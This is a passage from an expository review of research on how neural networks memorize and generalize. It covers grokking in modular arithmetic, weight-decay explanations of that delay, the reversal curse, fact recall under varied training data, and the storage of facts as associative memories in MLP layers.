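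The best-known run used division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The network trained on half of the 9,312 equations and got nearly all of them right in under 1,000 steps. After 100,000 steps, its accuracy on the other half was still barely above the 1% expected from guessing. Its loss on these unseen equations had risen since roughly step 100, so for most of that time it was growing more confident in wrong answers. After about a million steps, it got nearly all of them right too.

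Power and colleagues chose the settings for this run to show how late generalization can begin. Training and test accuracy tended to rise together when the network trained on a larger share of a table, but the delay grew quickly as that share shrank. On a table for combining reorderings of five objects, when the network trained on about 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%, while the time needed to fit the training equations hardly changed. More data and more training computation could therefore partly replace each other. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data the network needed compared with most other changes to training.

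The network did not learn some rules, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. Although this formula is short, the network treated the table as if it were random. It did learn a strange-looking operation that divides x by y when y is odd and subtracts y from x when y is even.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 pairs. After about 10,000 passes over the data, it could answer almost all the others. The network had room to memorize the whole table instead of finding the rule. The answers carry about 87,000 bits, and even at the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured in similar models, the network's more than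 200,000 parameters could store over 150,000 bits.

The network placed the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and added them by adding their angles. For a modulus P, the angle of a number a is wa, where w = 2πk/P. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the sequence from 0 to P − 1 goes round the circle. The network's first layer turns each input into the sine and cosine of its angle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs, using identities from school trigonometry:

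cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output layer gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer.

For example, 3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1. With k = 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°. The cosine and sine are −0.901 and 0.434 for 3, and −0.223 and −0.975 for 5. The identities combine these into 0.623 and 0.782, the cosine and sine of 51.4°, which is the angle of 1. The table gives the scores for every candidate, first with one frequency and then with two.

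| Candidate answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but adding a second raises that answer's margin over the next-best answer from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency would give a margin of only 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five frequencies, whose waves add up at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

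They checked this account by altering the network. When they removed everything from its output except the waves at the five frequencies, its loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly harmful. Removing any one of the five raised the loss substantially. The details vary between networks, however. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer networks without attention use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, far more than one-layer transformers do, and different training settings can produce different mechanisms.

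### Progress before test accuracy moves

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they went back through training and used two measures to look for the rule before it affected test accuracy. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output contains only the waves at those frequencies, so it falls as the rule takes shape. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those waves are removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorized answers. The two measures divide training into three phases.

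| Phase | Passes over the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Ordinary test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Falls suddenly |

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation. The circuit for addition grew gradually over thousands of passes while training and test loss stayed flat. Test accuracy jumped only during cleanup, when weight decay removed most of the memorized material. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) attribute the delay to noise from the memorized answers, which had outweighed the circuit's answers to new questions until cleanup.

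A network can therefore be forming a rule while its test score stays flat. But Nanda and colleagues could calculate these measures only after they had reverse-engineered the trained network, and they could not predict when the test score would jump.

### The cost of storing examples and the cost of a rule

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that further training can change a network that already gets every training example right, because perfect accuracy does not mean the lowest possible loss. A network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Raising the logits of the right answers makes the network more confident and lowers its loss. But larger logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes much as the Rules-and-Facts model does. Varma and colleagues call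 a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. When the rule's circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one, training can lower the sum of the loss and the penalty by strengthening the rule and weakening the memorized answers, while training accuracy stays at 100%.

The delay also requires the network to learn the memorizing circuit faster than the generalizing one. Varma and colleagues built a simulation in which two fixed lookup tables represented these circuits. Generalization was delayed when the generalizing table was more efficient but slower to learn. If it was less efficient, it never took over, and if it was equally quick to learn, there was no delay.

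The amount of data determines which circuit needs smaller weights to produce the same logits. A new example that obeys the rule requires no change to the rule's circuit, so the size of its weights stays fixed. The memorizing circuit has to change for almost every new example, so it needs larger weights as the dataset grows. Memorizing should therefore need smaller weights for very small datasets, and the rule should need smaller weights above some critical dataset size. This resembles the earlier comparison between a list of sums and a short program that prints them, but with weight size in place of bits.

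Varma and colleagues used addition modulo 113 to measure how large a network's weights must be to produce a given logit. Networks trained on random labels could only memorize, and they needed larger weights as the dataset grew. In networks that relied almost entirely on the sine-and-cosine circuit, the required weight size did not depend on the amount of data.

The theory also predicted an effect nobody had reported, that a network that has learned the rule should lose it if training continues on a dataset below the critical size, where memorizing is the more efficient solution. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table, then on small parts of it, and saw this "ungrokking". Below a fairly sharp threshold in dataset size, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Changing the strength of weight decay did not move the threshold, as expected if it depends only on which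 circuit is more efficient. The networks lost the rule even though every equation in the smaller datasets obeyed it.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of both. To look for this partial grokking, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 equations each. At least six clearly ended up partially grokked, including one whose test accuracy rose to 83% late in training and stayed there. Many others paused at middling accuracy for millions of passes before they learned the rule completely. This is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking is, because the theory allowed partial grokking but did not require it. Varma and colleagues also suspect that some of the six would have improved further with more training.

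### Grokking without weight decay

The efficiency account relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that training still favours efficient circuits without weight decay, but less strongly, which would explain why grokking then usually takes longer.

Nanda and colleagues found no grokking in their networks without some form of regularization. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) traced such failures to rounding. Once a network has fitted its training examples, it can lower the loss most easily by scaling up all its logits, which makes it more confident without changing any answer. Computers usually store these numbers with about seven significant digits. When the right answer's logit exceeds every other logit by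 about 17, the other answers' contributions are too small to register, the computed loss becomes exactly zero, and the network stops learning the right answer from that example.

Prieto and colleagues replaced the usual formula for turning logits into probabilities with one that grows more slowly and avoids this rounding. Networks then grokked without any regularization, including on addition modulo 113 with 40% of the pairs, where they had previously stayed at chance. Their weights grew substantially in the process. Prieto and colleagues also removed the part of each update that only scales up the logits, and the networks generalized with almost no delay. Much of the delay in grokking may therefore be training that only raises the probability of answers the network already gives.

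These results show that a network can generalize without shrinking its weights. They are weaker evidence against the efficiency explanation, because a rule can still produce larger logits than memorization does from the same amount of weight, even as the total weight grows.

In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) produced grokking on addition modulo 97 by replacing weight decay with penalties that favour either weights with many zeros or matrices of low rank. They also proved that the delay is proportional to 1/(learning rate × strength of the penalty) under certain conditions, including that the penalty favours a property the general solution has. In one of their simpler problems, the network had to recover a list of numbers that were mostly zero. With weight decay alone, the test error changed suddenly late in training, but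 the network never found the right list. It did find the list with a penalty that favoured zeros, and deeper networks found it with no explicit penalty.

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives a more exact timetable for linear models. After such a model has fitted its training data, there are still ways to change its parameters that affect its answers to new questions but leave its training answers alone. The training examples exert no pull in these directions, so only weight decay moves the parameters, and it moves them slowly. The number of steps needed is approximately

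(1 − β)/(ηλ) × ln(d₀/ε)

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and β is the momentum, or the share of each update that carries over to the next. The leftover part of the parameters shrinks from size d₀ to size ε in that time. With η = 0.2, λ = 0.0003 and β = 0.9, it takes about 3,800 steps to shrink tenfold, and halving the weight decay doubles the wait.

Kim tested the formula on a small nonlinear network that learned addition modulo 17 with the same three settings. The network fitted its 158 training pairs after about 400 steps and reached 90% test accuracy after about 10,500. Kim tried 27 combinations of the settings, and in the runs that reached 90%, the time taken was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). All the runs started from the same parameters, which Kim had made large so that the network would memorize first. The theory does not cover grokking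 without weight decay or explain why test accuracy jumps so abruptly.

Weight decay thus seems to control how quickly grokking occurs in networks that use it, although grokking can also occur without it. Within a fixed training budget, a network can learn the same rule early, late or not at all, depending on settings unrelated to the rule or the number of parameters.

### Rules that apply to stored facts

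Modular addition is purely rule-governed, but *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied rules that a network can apply only if it has also stored arbitrary facts. One rule was composition: if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. The other was comparison, such as using two people's ages to work out who is younger. The network had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

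For composition, Wang and colleagues generated 40,000 random facts about 2,000 invented entities. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all of these facts and on many conclusions that followed from pairs of them, but they kept 5% of the facts out of every training conclusion. They tested the network on two kinds of new conclusions. The easier kind combined facts that had appeared in other conclusions during training, and the harder kind combined facts from the 5% that had not.

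The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on the easier test had not exceeded 9.2%. With around 50 times as much training, it became almost perfect on that test, but it had made no progress on the harder test after 2 million steps. This was a recall failure, because the network could produce both facts and had learned to compose others like them. A similar network also grokked the comparison task and passed both tests.

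To find out why, Wang and colleagues swapped internal states between runs on different questions and recorded which swaps changed the answer. For composition, the network's lower layers looked up the first fact and found the entity that linked the two, Michelle in the example. The upper layers then looked up the second fact about her. A transformer's layers do not share parameters, so the upper layers needed their own copy of any fact they had to look up. Storing that copy helped the network fit its training data only if the fact had served as the second step of some conclusion. Facts that had appeared only on their own were stored in the lower layers, where the second step could not reach them.

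In the comparison task, the lower layers looked up both facts at the same time, and the upper layers only compared the results. One copy of each fact was enough, so it made no difference whether a fact had appeared in a comparison before.

A larger model learned composition in fewer training steps but still failed the harder test. Letting different layers share parameters did help, because a fact stored once was then available at both steps of the composition.

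Wang and colleagues also question whether dataset size is what matters for grokking. When they added entities but kept the same number of conclusions per single fact, the delay in generalization relative to fitting the training data hardly changed. When they raised that number, generalization came sooner. With 18 conclusions per fact, the network reached 96.7% on the easier test before it had finished fitting its training data.

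This fits the efficiency account better than it may appear to. With 7.2 conclusions per fact, a network that memorized everything would store about 314,000 items, whereas the composing circuit needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. Adding entities increases both figures in proportion, while adding conclusions per fact increases only the number of items to memorize. In modular addition, the rule takes a fixed amount of storage, so a larger dataset always makes memorizing relatively less efficient. When a rule operates on arbitrary facts, the storage it needs grows with the number of facts, so memorizing becomes relatively less efficient only if the ratio of conclusions to facts rises.

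In a harder comparison task, Wang and colleagues left out the attribute values of some entities and gave the network only some of the comparisons between those entities and others. The network answered 99.3% of the questions that required combining several of these comparisons. Its internal states showed that it had inferred most of the missing values, which it would otherwise have had to store as arbitrary facts.

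### Does it happen in large-scale pretraining?

All these networks made many passes over small, clean datasets. A large language model sees most of its training text only once or a few times, and that text mixes thousands of rules with many kinds of facts. Grokking also tends to be milder on natural data. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but only in an unusual set-up, and the effect was weaker than in arithmetic.

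Researchers have also come to use "grokking" more loosely. Morris and colleagues, for example, first used it for the improvement that begins when the data exceed a model's capacity.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalization by comparing ten checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. They describe "local" grokking, in which loss on different groups of training examples levelled off at different times and accuracy on related benchmark questions rose later. The delay was longer for the groups that the model learned last. They found no single moment at which the model had fitted most of its data and then began to generalize.

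Li and colleagues' evidence is hard to interpret. They counted an example as memorized once its loss was low and stable, even if the model had not yet trained on it, so the label includes examples that the model could predict from general patterns. They also grouped the benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so accuracy within each group jumps by construction. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, add that Li and colleagues briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the results may not reflect pretraining alone.

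Muckatira and colleagues tested grammar instead, in models with 35 to 130 million parameters, over the first 2,000 steps of training on web text. Each test item paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". The model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. They split the items by whether the phrase being tested, "this sketch" or "this sketches" in this example, appeared word for word in the training text.

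For five types of grammar, models with 60 million parameters reached 80% accuracy on phrases from the training text 100 to 900 steps before they reached it on unseen phrases. A sixth type showed no lag. Random divisions of the same items did not produce comparable lags. The number of bits needed to encode the unseen phrases also fell mostly during the lag, which suggests that the models were learning the pattern then.

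This effect is much smaller than a thousandfold delay, and it does not require the models to have memorized anything. They may have seen the same grammatical rule in many other phrases. Phrases that occur in web text also tend to contain more common words, which could make them easier from the start. An item counted as seen if its phrase appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even if the model could already answer it correctly when the phrase appeared.

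## Experiments on how stored facts carry over to new questions

Some of the transformers that grokked composition could reproduce a fact perfectly but could not use it as the second step of an inference. Models also fail to use stored facts in simpler tasks. A person who learns that Mary is Tom's mother can answer a reworded question about it, name Mary's son, and combine the fact with others about Mary. The fact is arbitrary, but these uses of it follow rules that apply to every mother and child.

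### Reciting a biography and answering a question

Before they measured capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether models can answer questions about text they have memorized. They generated one six-sentence biography for each of 100,000 invented people, always with the attributes in the same order, and trained transformers from scratch on these biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people, as they later did in the capacity experiments.

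By the end of the initial training, the models predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. But after fine-tuning, they answered only 9.7% of questions about the other half correctly. A shortage of parameters cannot explain this, because a model with 682 million parameters, or nearly 7,000 per person, also failed after 1,350 passes over the biographies.

The models did best on birth dates, at 33%, and the birth date always came right after the name. To find out why position mattered, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read each attribute from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. The classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had linked the employer to the text between the name and the employer (the birth date,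 university and major) instead of to the name itself, which is all a question supplies.

Varied biographies removed most of the failure.

| Biographies for each person | Accuracy on questions about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, in a fixed order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

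When both wording and order vary, the name is the only thing that reliably comes before the employer. In that case, the classifier could identify all six attributes almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared.

Two other changes raised accuracy even when the people in the test had only one biography each. Mixing questions about half the people into the initial training raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, and giving some people several varied biographies raised accuracy for those with only one. In both cases the models seem to have learned a general way of linking facts to names and applied it to people whose own biographies did not require it.

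### How much variety a fact needs

In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) varied the contexts in which each fact appeared while keeping its number of appearances roughly constant. They trained small transformers on sequences of 50 tokens, most of which were meaningless filler that followed one of ten statistical templates. Each of the 100 facts was a pair of tokens inserted into the filler. A fact appeared in one to nine of the templates during training, and the researchers then tested it in the others.

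With only one or two templates per fact, the transformers recalled the facts perfectly in familiar templates but often failed in new ones, and more training did not help. The failure was much milder when every template put the facts in the same positions. More varied templates slowed learning. After 3,000 steps, models trained with a moderate variety of templates had the best recall in new ones, and models trained with the most variety did not catch up until about step 16,000.

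The networks found the general solution when the data were varied, so they had enough parameters for it. Behnia and colleagues also copied two layers from a model trained on varied data into a new model and froze them. One layer turns tokens into numbers, and the other turns numbers back into tokens. The new model could then learn from data with little variety to recall facts in new templates. Copying only one of the layers did not repair its recall.

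A model may still be unable to reason with a fact after training on varied wordings of it. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, taught pretrained models the capitals of 20 invented countries and the animal that each capital was famous for. One set of texts stated every fact in ten wordings. The other set only implied each fact, for example by assigning colours to several cities and then stating the colour of the country's capital. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

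| Question | Facts stated | Facts implied |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58% | 99% |
| Reversed | 53% | 98% |
| Comparing two cities' animals | 65% | 84% |
| Combining two facts | 39% | 93% |

Models trained on the stated facts gave a capital's name about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is" as after "The capital city of Andoria is not". They had mostly learned which words occur together. To predict a colour in the implied version, a model has to know which city is the capital and use that knowledge. More parameters did not make up for the difference between the two versions. A 70-billion-parameter model, trained with an adapter on the stated facts, correctly answered 35% of the questions that combined two facts.

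### The plateau before recall

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked how models learned varied biographies, testing recall with sentence wordings kept out of training. The models went through three stages. They first learned the general statistics of the biographies, such as how common each university was. Their loss then plateaued near the lowest value possible for a model that knows nothing about particular people. They started to link people with their attributes only after this plateau, which lasted longer when the data contained more people.

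During the plateau, the models were forming the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the place where an attribute must appear. Zucchet and colleagues showed this by copying the attention patterns of a more advanced model into a new one as it trained, which shortened the plateau. The same patterns work for every person, so the models had to learn something rule-governed before they could store arbitrary facts efficiently. This may help explain why Nguyen and colleagues' transformers stored new strings faster after practice on old ones.

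The plateau was shorter when a few people appeared much more often than the rest, but this left fewer exposures to the rare people. Zucchet and colleagues could avoid this by training on a small group first and then on everyone equally. Changing the order of the data can thus speed up the learning of facts without changing the number of parameters.

As the models began to recall facts, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in the training data. Fine-tuning on biographies of these new people quickly damaged the models' memory of the original people, and mixing old biographies into the new data only partly prevented this.

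### Asking for a fact in reverse

A reworded question still gives the name and asks for the attribute. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could also answer questions that reverse the order in which they learned a fact. The models were fine-tuned on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One set of 30 facts always put the name first, and another always put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept this order. A third set gave its facts in both orders, so that the models could learn that such statements are reversible. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters.

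| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The score was 50% partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. On reversed questions, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. Smaller models also failed, as did a model trained on 40,000 examples instead of 3,000. Yet models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. Allen-Zhu and Li independently found the same failure in models trained from scratch, so fine-tuning is not the cause. In a test on real celebrities, where the experimenters did not control the training text, GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time.

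### Why reversal fails

Next-token training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this training does not directly raise the probability of A after B.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, worked out the consequences for a one-layer transformer. The model stores facts in a grid of weights, with one weight for each pair of input and output names. Among the grids that fit the training data, training favours one with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower for grids with repeated structure. The table shows a simplified version with one couple, whose identity sentences are "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob".

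| Weight | Trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" | Trained on the identity sentences as well |
|---|---|---|
| From Alice to Bob | 1 | 1 |
| From Alice to Alice | 0 | 1 |
| From Bob to Bob | 0 | 1 |
| From Bob to Alice | 0 | 1 |
| Nuclear norm | 1 | 2 |

With the first sentence alone, the smallest grid has a reverse weight of zero. With the identity sentences, a reverse weight of zero would give a norm of 2.24, so training makes the weight nonzero even though no sentence states the reverse fact. The word "husband" or "wife" then determines which of the two names the model gives. The proof assumes that the model represents these two words as exact opposites.

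The plain identity sentences did not work in a real model with 1 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues had to use "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" instead, which raised accuracy on reversed questions from about zero to 50%. This sentence shows the model that "wife" reverses "husband", but it doesn't link Bob's name to Alice's. Accuracy was close to 100% when every name was a single token and 10% when names had three tokens.

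In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) also found that the form of people's names affected whether models could reverse facts. They trained transformers on many facts in both directions and on others in only one. When each person was represented by a single symbol, the models ranked the right answer at or near the top for most of the missing reversals. When the same people had two-token names that partly overlapped with other people's names, accuracy was 0%.

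Wang and Sun suggest two reasons why models fail to reverse facts. A transformer represents a person differently when the name is in its input than when it is about to output the name, so it cannot treat the two as the same person. Learning about one person also disturbs what it has stored about people with similar names. A redesigned model that predicted internal representations instead of words could reverse facts, but it did worse as more people shared a name. Making it wider helped only a little, but a special memory layer with about the same number of parameters helped much more. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) offers another explanation, a bias in how language models recall facts.

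### Training that includes the reverse direction

Most successful remedies train the model in the missing direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Other methods hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to fill them in. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal test for GLM, a model trained to fill gaps, and 0% for Llama.

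*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) investigated what such training changes. A gap-filling model correctly answered 86% of reversed questions about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, and an ordinary model trained on sentences with gaps answered 45%. Both scored 0% when the training never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for. The paper also found little sign in the models' internal states that the two directions of a fact were stored together, although its test could detect only linear relationships. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that a fact stored in both directions takes about as much space as two unrelated facts. The training may therefore add a second arbitrary association for each fact without teaching the model a rule for reversing facts.

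Training models to fill gaps in text has not helped with every kind of question. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained this way could not answer questions about the biographies they were trained on, however varied those biographies were, unless the answer was one word or several independent words. Coda-Forno and colleagues got better results, possibly because they started from a pretrained model and tested it on sentences with a gap.

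A model can also write the missing training text itself. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) put the training facts in a model's prompt, had it write reversals and other inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on the reversed celebrity questions rose from near zero to about the level the model reached with the facts in its prompt. The method uses more training computation but no extra parameters.

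Lampinen and colleagues also found that models had some ability to reverse facts without this help when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which makes it easier to answer that an eagle is a bird. The reversed fact is then not fully arbitrary, because the model can partly infer it from other facts.

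### Making facts learned by rote usable

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) found in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* that memorizing one fixed string can be a good way to learn a fact, despite the importance of varied wording. They first had a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters memorize 100 invented facts for each of five relations, such as "mother". Each fact consisted of a name, a meaningless token and another name, and all facts about the same relation shared the same token. After 20 passes, the model's accuracy on ordinary questions was 36%. They then fine-tuned it for a single pass on half the facts, using one meaningful wording such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Its accuracy with wordings it had never trained on rose to 76%.

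For facts about authors, training on one fact in one wording for eight passes was enough to reach 76% accuracy. More rote learning beforehand also helped, even after the model could recite every fact. With half the facts in the second phase, accuracy on new wordings rose from 89% after 6 passes of rote learning to 98% after 20. Wu and colleagues saw the same kind of improvement in eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

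These results seem to contradict those of Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models could recite every biography but did not learn to answer questions even after fine-tuning on half the people. The most likely explanation is that the models in the two studies linked the answers to different things. Other attributes came between the name and most answers in the fixed biographies, whereas only the meaningless token did in the rote facts, so fine-tuning only had to give that token a meaning. When Wu and colleagues left the token out and had the model memorize bare pairs of names, the second phase failed. Allen-Zhu and Li's models scored 33% on birth dates, which came directly after the name. This fits the explanation, as does Behnia and colleagues' finding that variety matters less when facts keep fixed positions.

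The experiments also differ in that Wu and colleagues taught only 500 facts to models already pretrained on English, while Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on 600,000. Pretraining is probably not the whole explanation, because Allen-Zhu and Li cite a later study that found the same failure in a pretrained Llama model. Neither group compared the two formats in one model.

Rote learning helped less with reversed questions and inference. After memorizing facts about mothers and practising reversed questions on some of them, the model correctly answered 26% of reversed questions about the others, compared with 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues had also included facts in both orders and found no benefit, but their models had not first memorized all the facts so thoroughly. On questions that combined two facts, rote learning raised accuracy from 14% to 36%. An answer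 counted as correct here if it appeared anywhere in 50 generated tokens, and on a multiple-choice version with 100 options the model reached only 16%. With the facts in its prompt, it correctly answered every reversed question and 95% of the combined ones.

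## Inspection of trained weights

Rewording or reversing a question can show that a model has stored a fact it cannot use, but not where the fact is stored. If a trained model kept facts in one part of its weights and rules in another, engineers might enlarge or repair one part without disturbing the other. Researchers have looked for this division by examining, changing and deleting weights. They have good evidence that the MLP layers play a large part in recalling facts. But those layers also hold general patterns, and an edit designed to remove memorized text also made the model worse at arithmetic.

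### Keys and values

The MLP layers contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading each of these layers as a memory. Leaving out constant terms, the layer computes

MLP(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the list of numbers that represents the text up to the current token. Each row of K is a "key", and the matching row of V is its "value". The layer compares x with every key to get a coefficient, and the function f, such as ReLU, sets negative coefficients to zero. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its coefficient.

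Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most. Graduate students found at least one shared pattern in every set. Few of the published examples look like facts. One key responded to text ending in "substitutes", another to time ranges such as "between 3 pm and 7", and another to passages about television shows.

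A single pair also rarely determined the model's prediction. A typical input activated hundreds of pairs in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual pair. Looking for one neuron per fact is therefore unlikely to work.

### Many facts in one grid of weights

An associative memory shows how facts can share weights. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces the standard construction to work by Kohonen in 1972. Each fact links a key vector k, such as a name, to a value vector v, such as a birth month. The outer product v kᵀ is a grid of numbers, each of which is one entry of v times one entry of k. The memory W is the sum of these grids:

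W = Σ vₜ kₜᵀ

Multiplying W by a key looks up its value:

W k = Σ vₜ (kₜ · k)

The dot product kₜ · k measures how much two keys overlap. For vectors of length 1, it is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The memory's answer is the month whose vector has the largest dot product with the result.

Suppose the vectors have only two entries, so that W has four weights and each vector can be drawn as a hand on a clock. The vectors for Ana, Ben and Cal point to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. The vectors for their birth months, March, June and October, point to the same three positions. Any two vectors at different positions have a dot product of −0.5. Looking up Ana therefore gives the March vector minus half the June vector and minus half the October vector. March scores 1.5 and the other two months score −0.75 each, so the lookup correctly returns March.

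Now add Dee, whose name points to 2 o'clock and whose birth month, January, points to 6 o'clock.

| Name | Right month's score, three facts | Best wrong score, three facts | Right month's score, four facts | Best wrong score, four facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.5 | −0.75 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Ben | 1.5 | −0.75 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Cal | 1.5 | −0.75 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Dee | – | – | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The memory now gives June as Dee's birth month, and the other three answers have become less secure. No choice of four weights would get all four months right. Dee's vector is the exact opposite of Cal's, so any grid gives them opposite outputs, and a grid that correctly selected January for Dee would wrongly select March for Cal.

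Interference is weaker in larger memories. With d entries per vector, at most d keys can be at right angles to one another, but random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles. The interference from N random facts is typically about √N/d, compared with a score of about 1 for the right answer. For d = 1,000, the interference is about 0.1 with 10,000 facts and 1 with a million.

In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved that an associative memory with d² weights can store a number of facts roughly proportional to d², apart from logarithmic factors, if every fact has a different answer. They proved a similar result for MLP layers, and showed that a one-layer transformer can store its facts in either the attention weights or the MLP weights. In their experiments, the number of parameters needed to store N facts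 grew in proportion to N log N. Picking one of N answers takes log₂ N bits, so this amounts to a fixed number of bits per parameter, as Allen-Zhu and Li found for biographies.

A stored fact may still be unusable if its margin, the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer, is small. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed fact-storing MLPs inside a transformer whose attention layer had to pick out a name from among meaningless tokens, and which passed on a slightly distorted version of it. The MLP gave the right answer for every undistorted name once all the margins were above zero, but the whole transformer became accurate only when the margins were clearly larger. Widening the MLP increased the margins, so in this case more parameters also fixed a recall failure.

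Garcia and colleagues also proved that almost any MLP can be rewritten exactly as an associative memory of examples, after a correction for the overlap between its internal features. The proof applies whether the MLP has learned facts or a rule such as addition, so being able to describe a layer as a memory does not show that it has memorized anything.

### Tracing and editing single facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method called causal tracing to look for where a trained language model stores facts. The method runs the model three times. In the first run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers record its internal states. In the second, they add random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which usually stops the model from answering correctly. In the third, they keep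 the noise but restore some of the recorded states and measure how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

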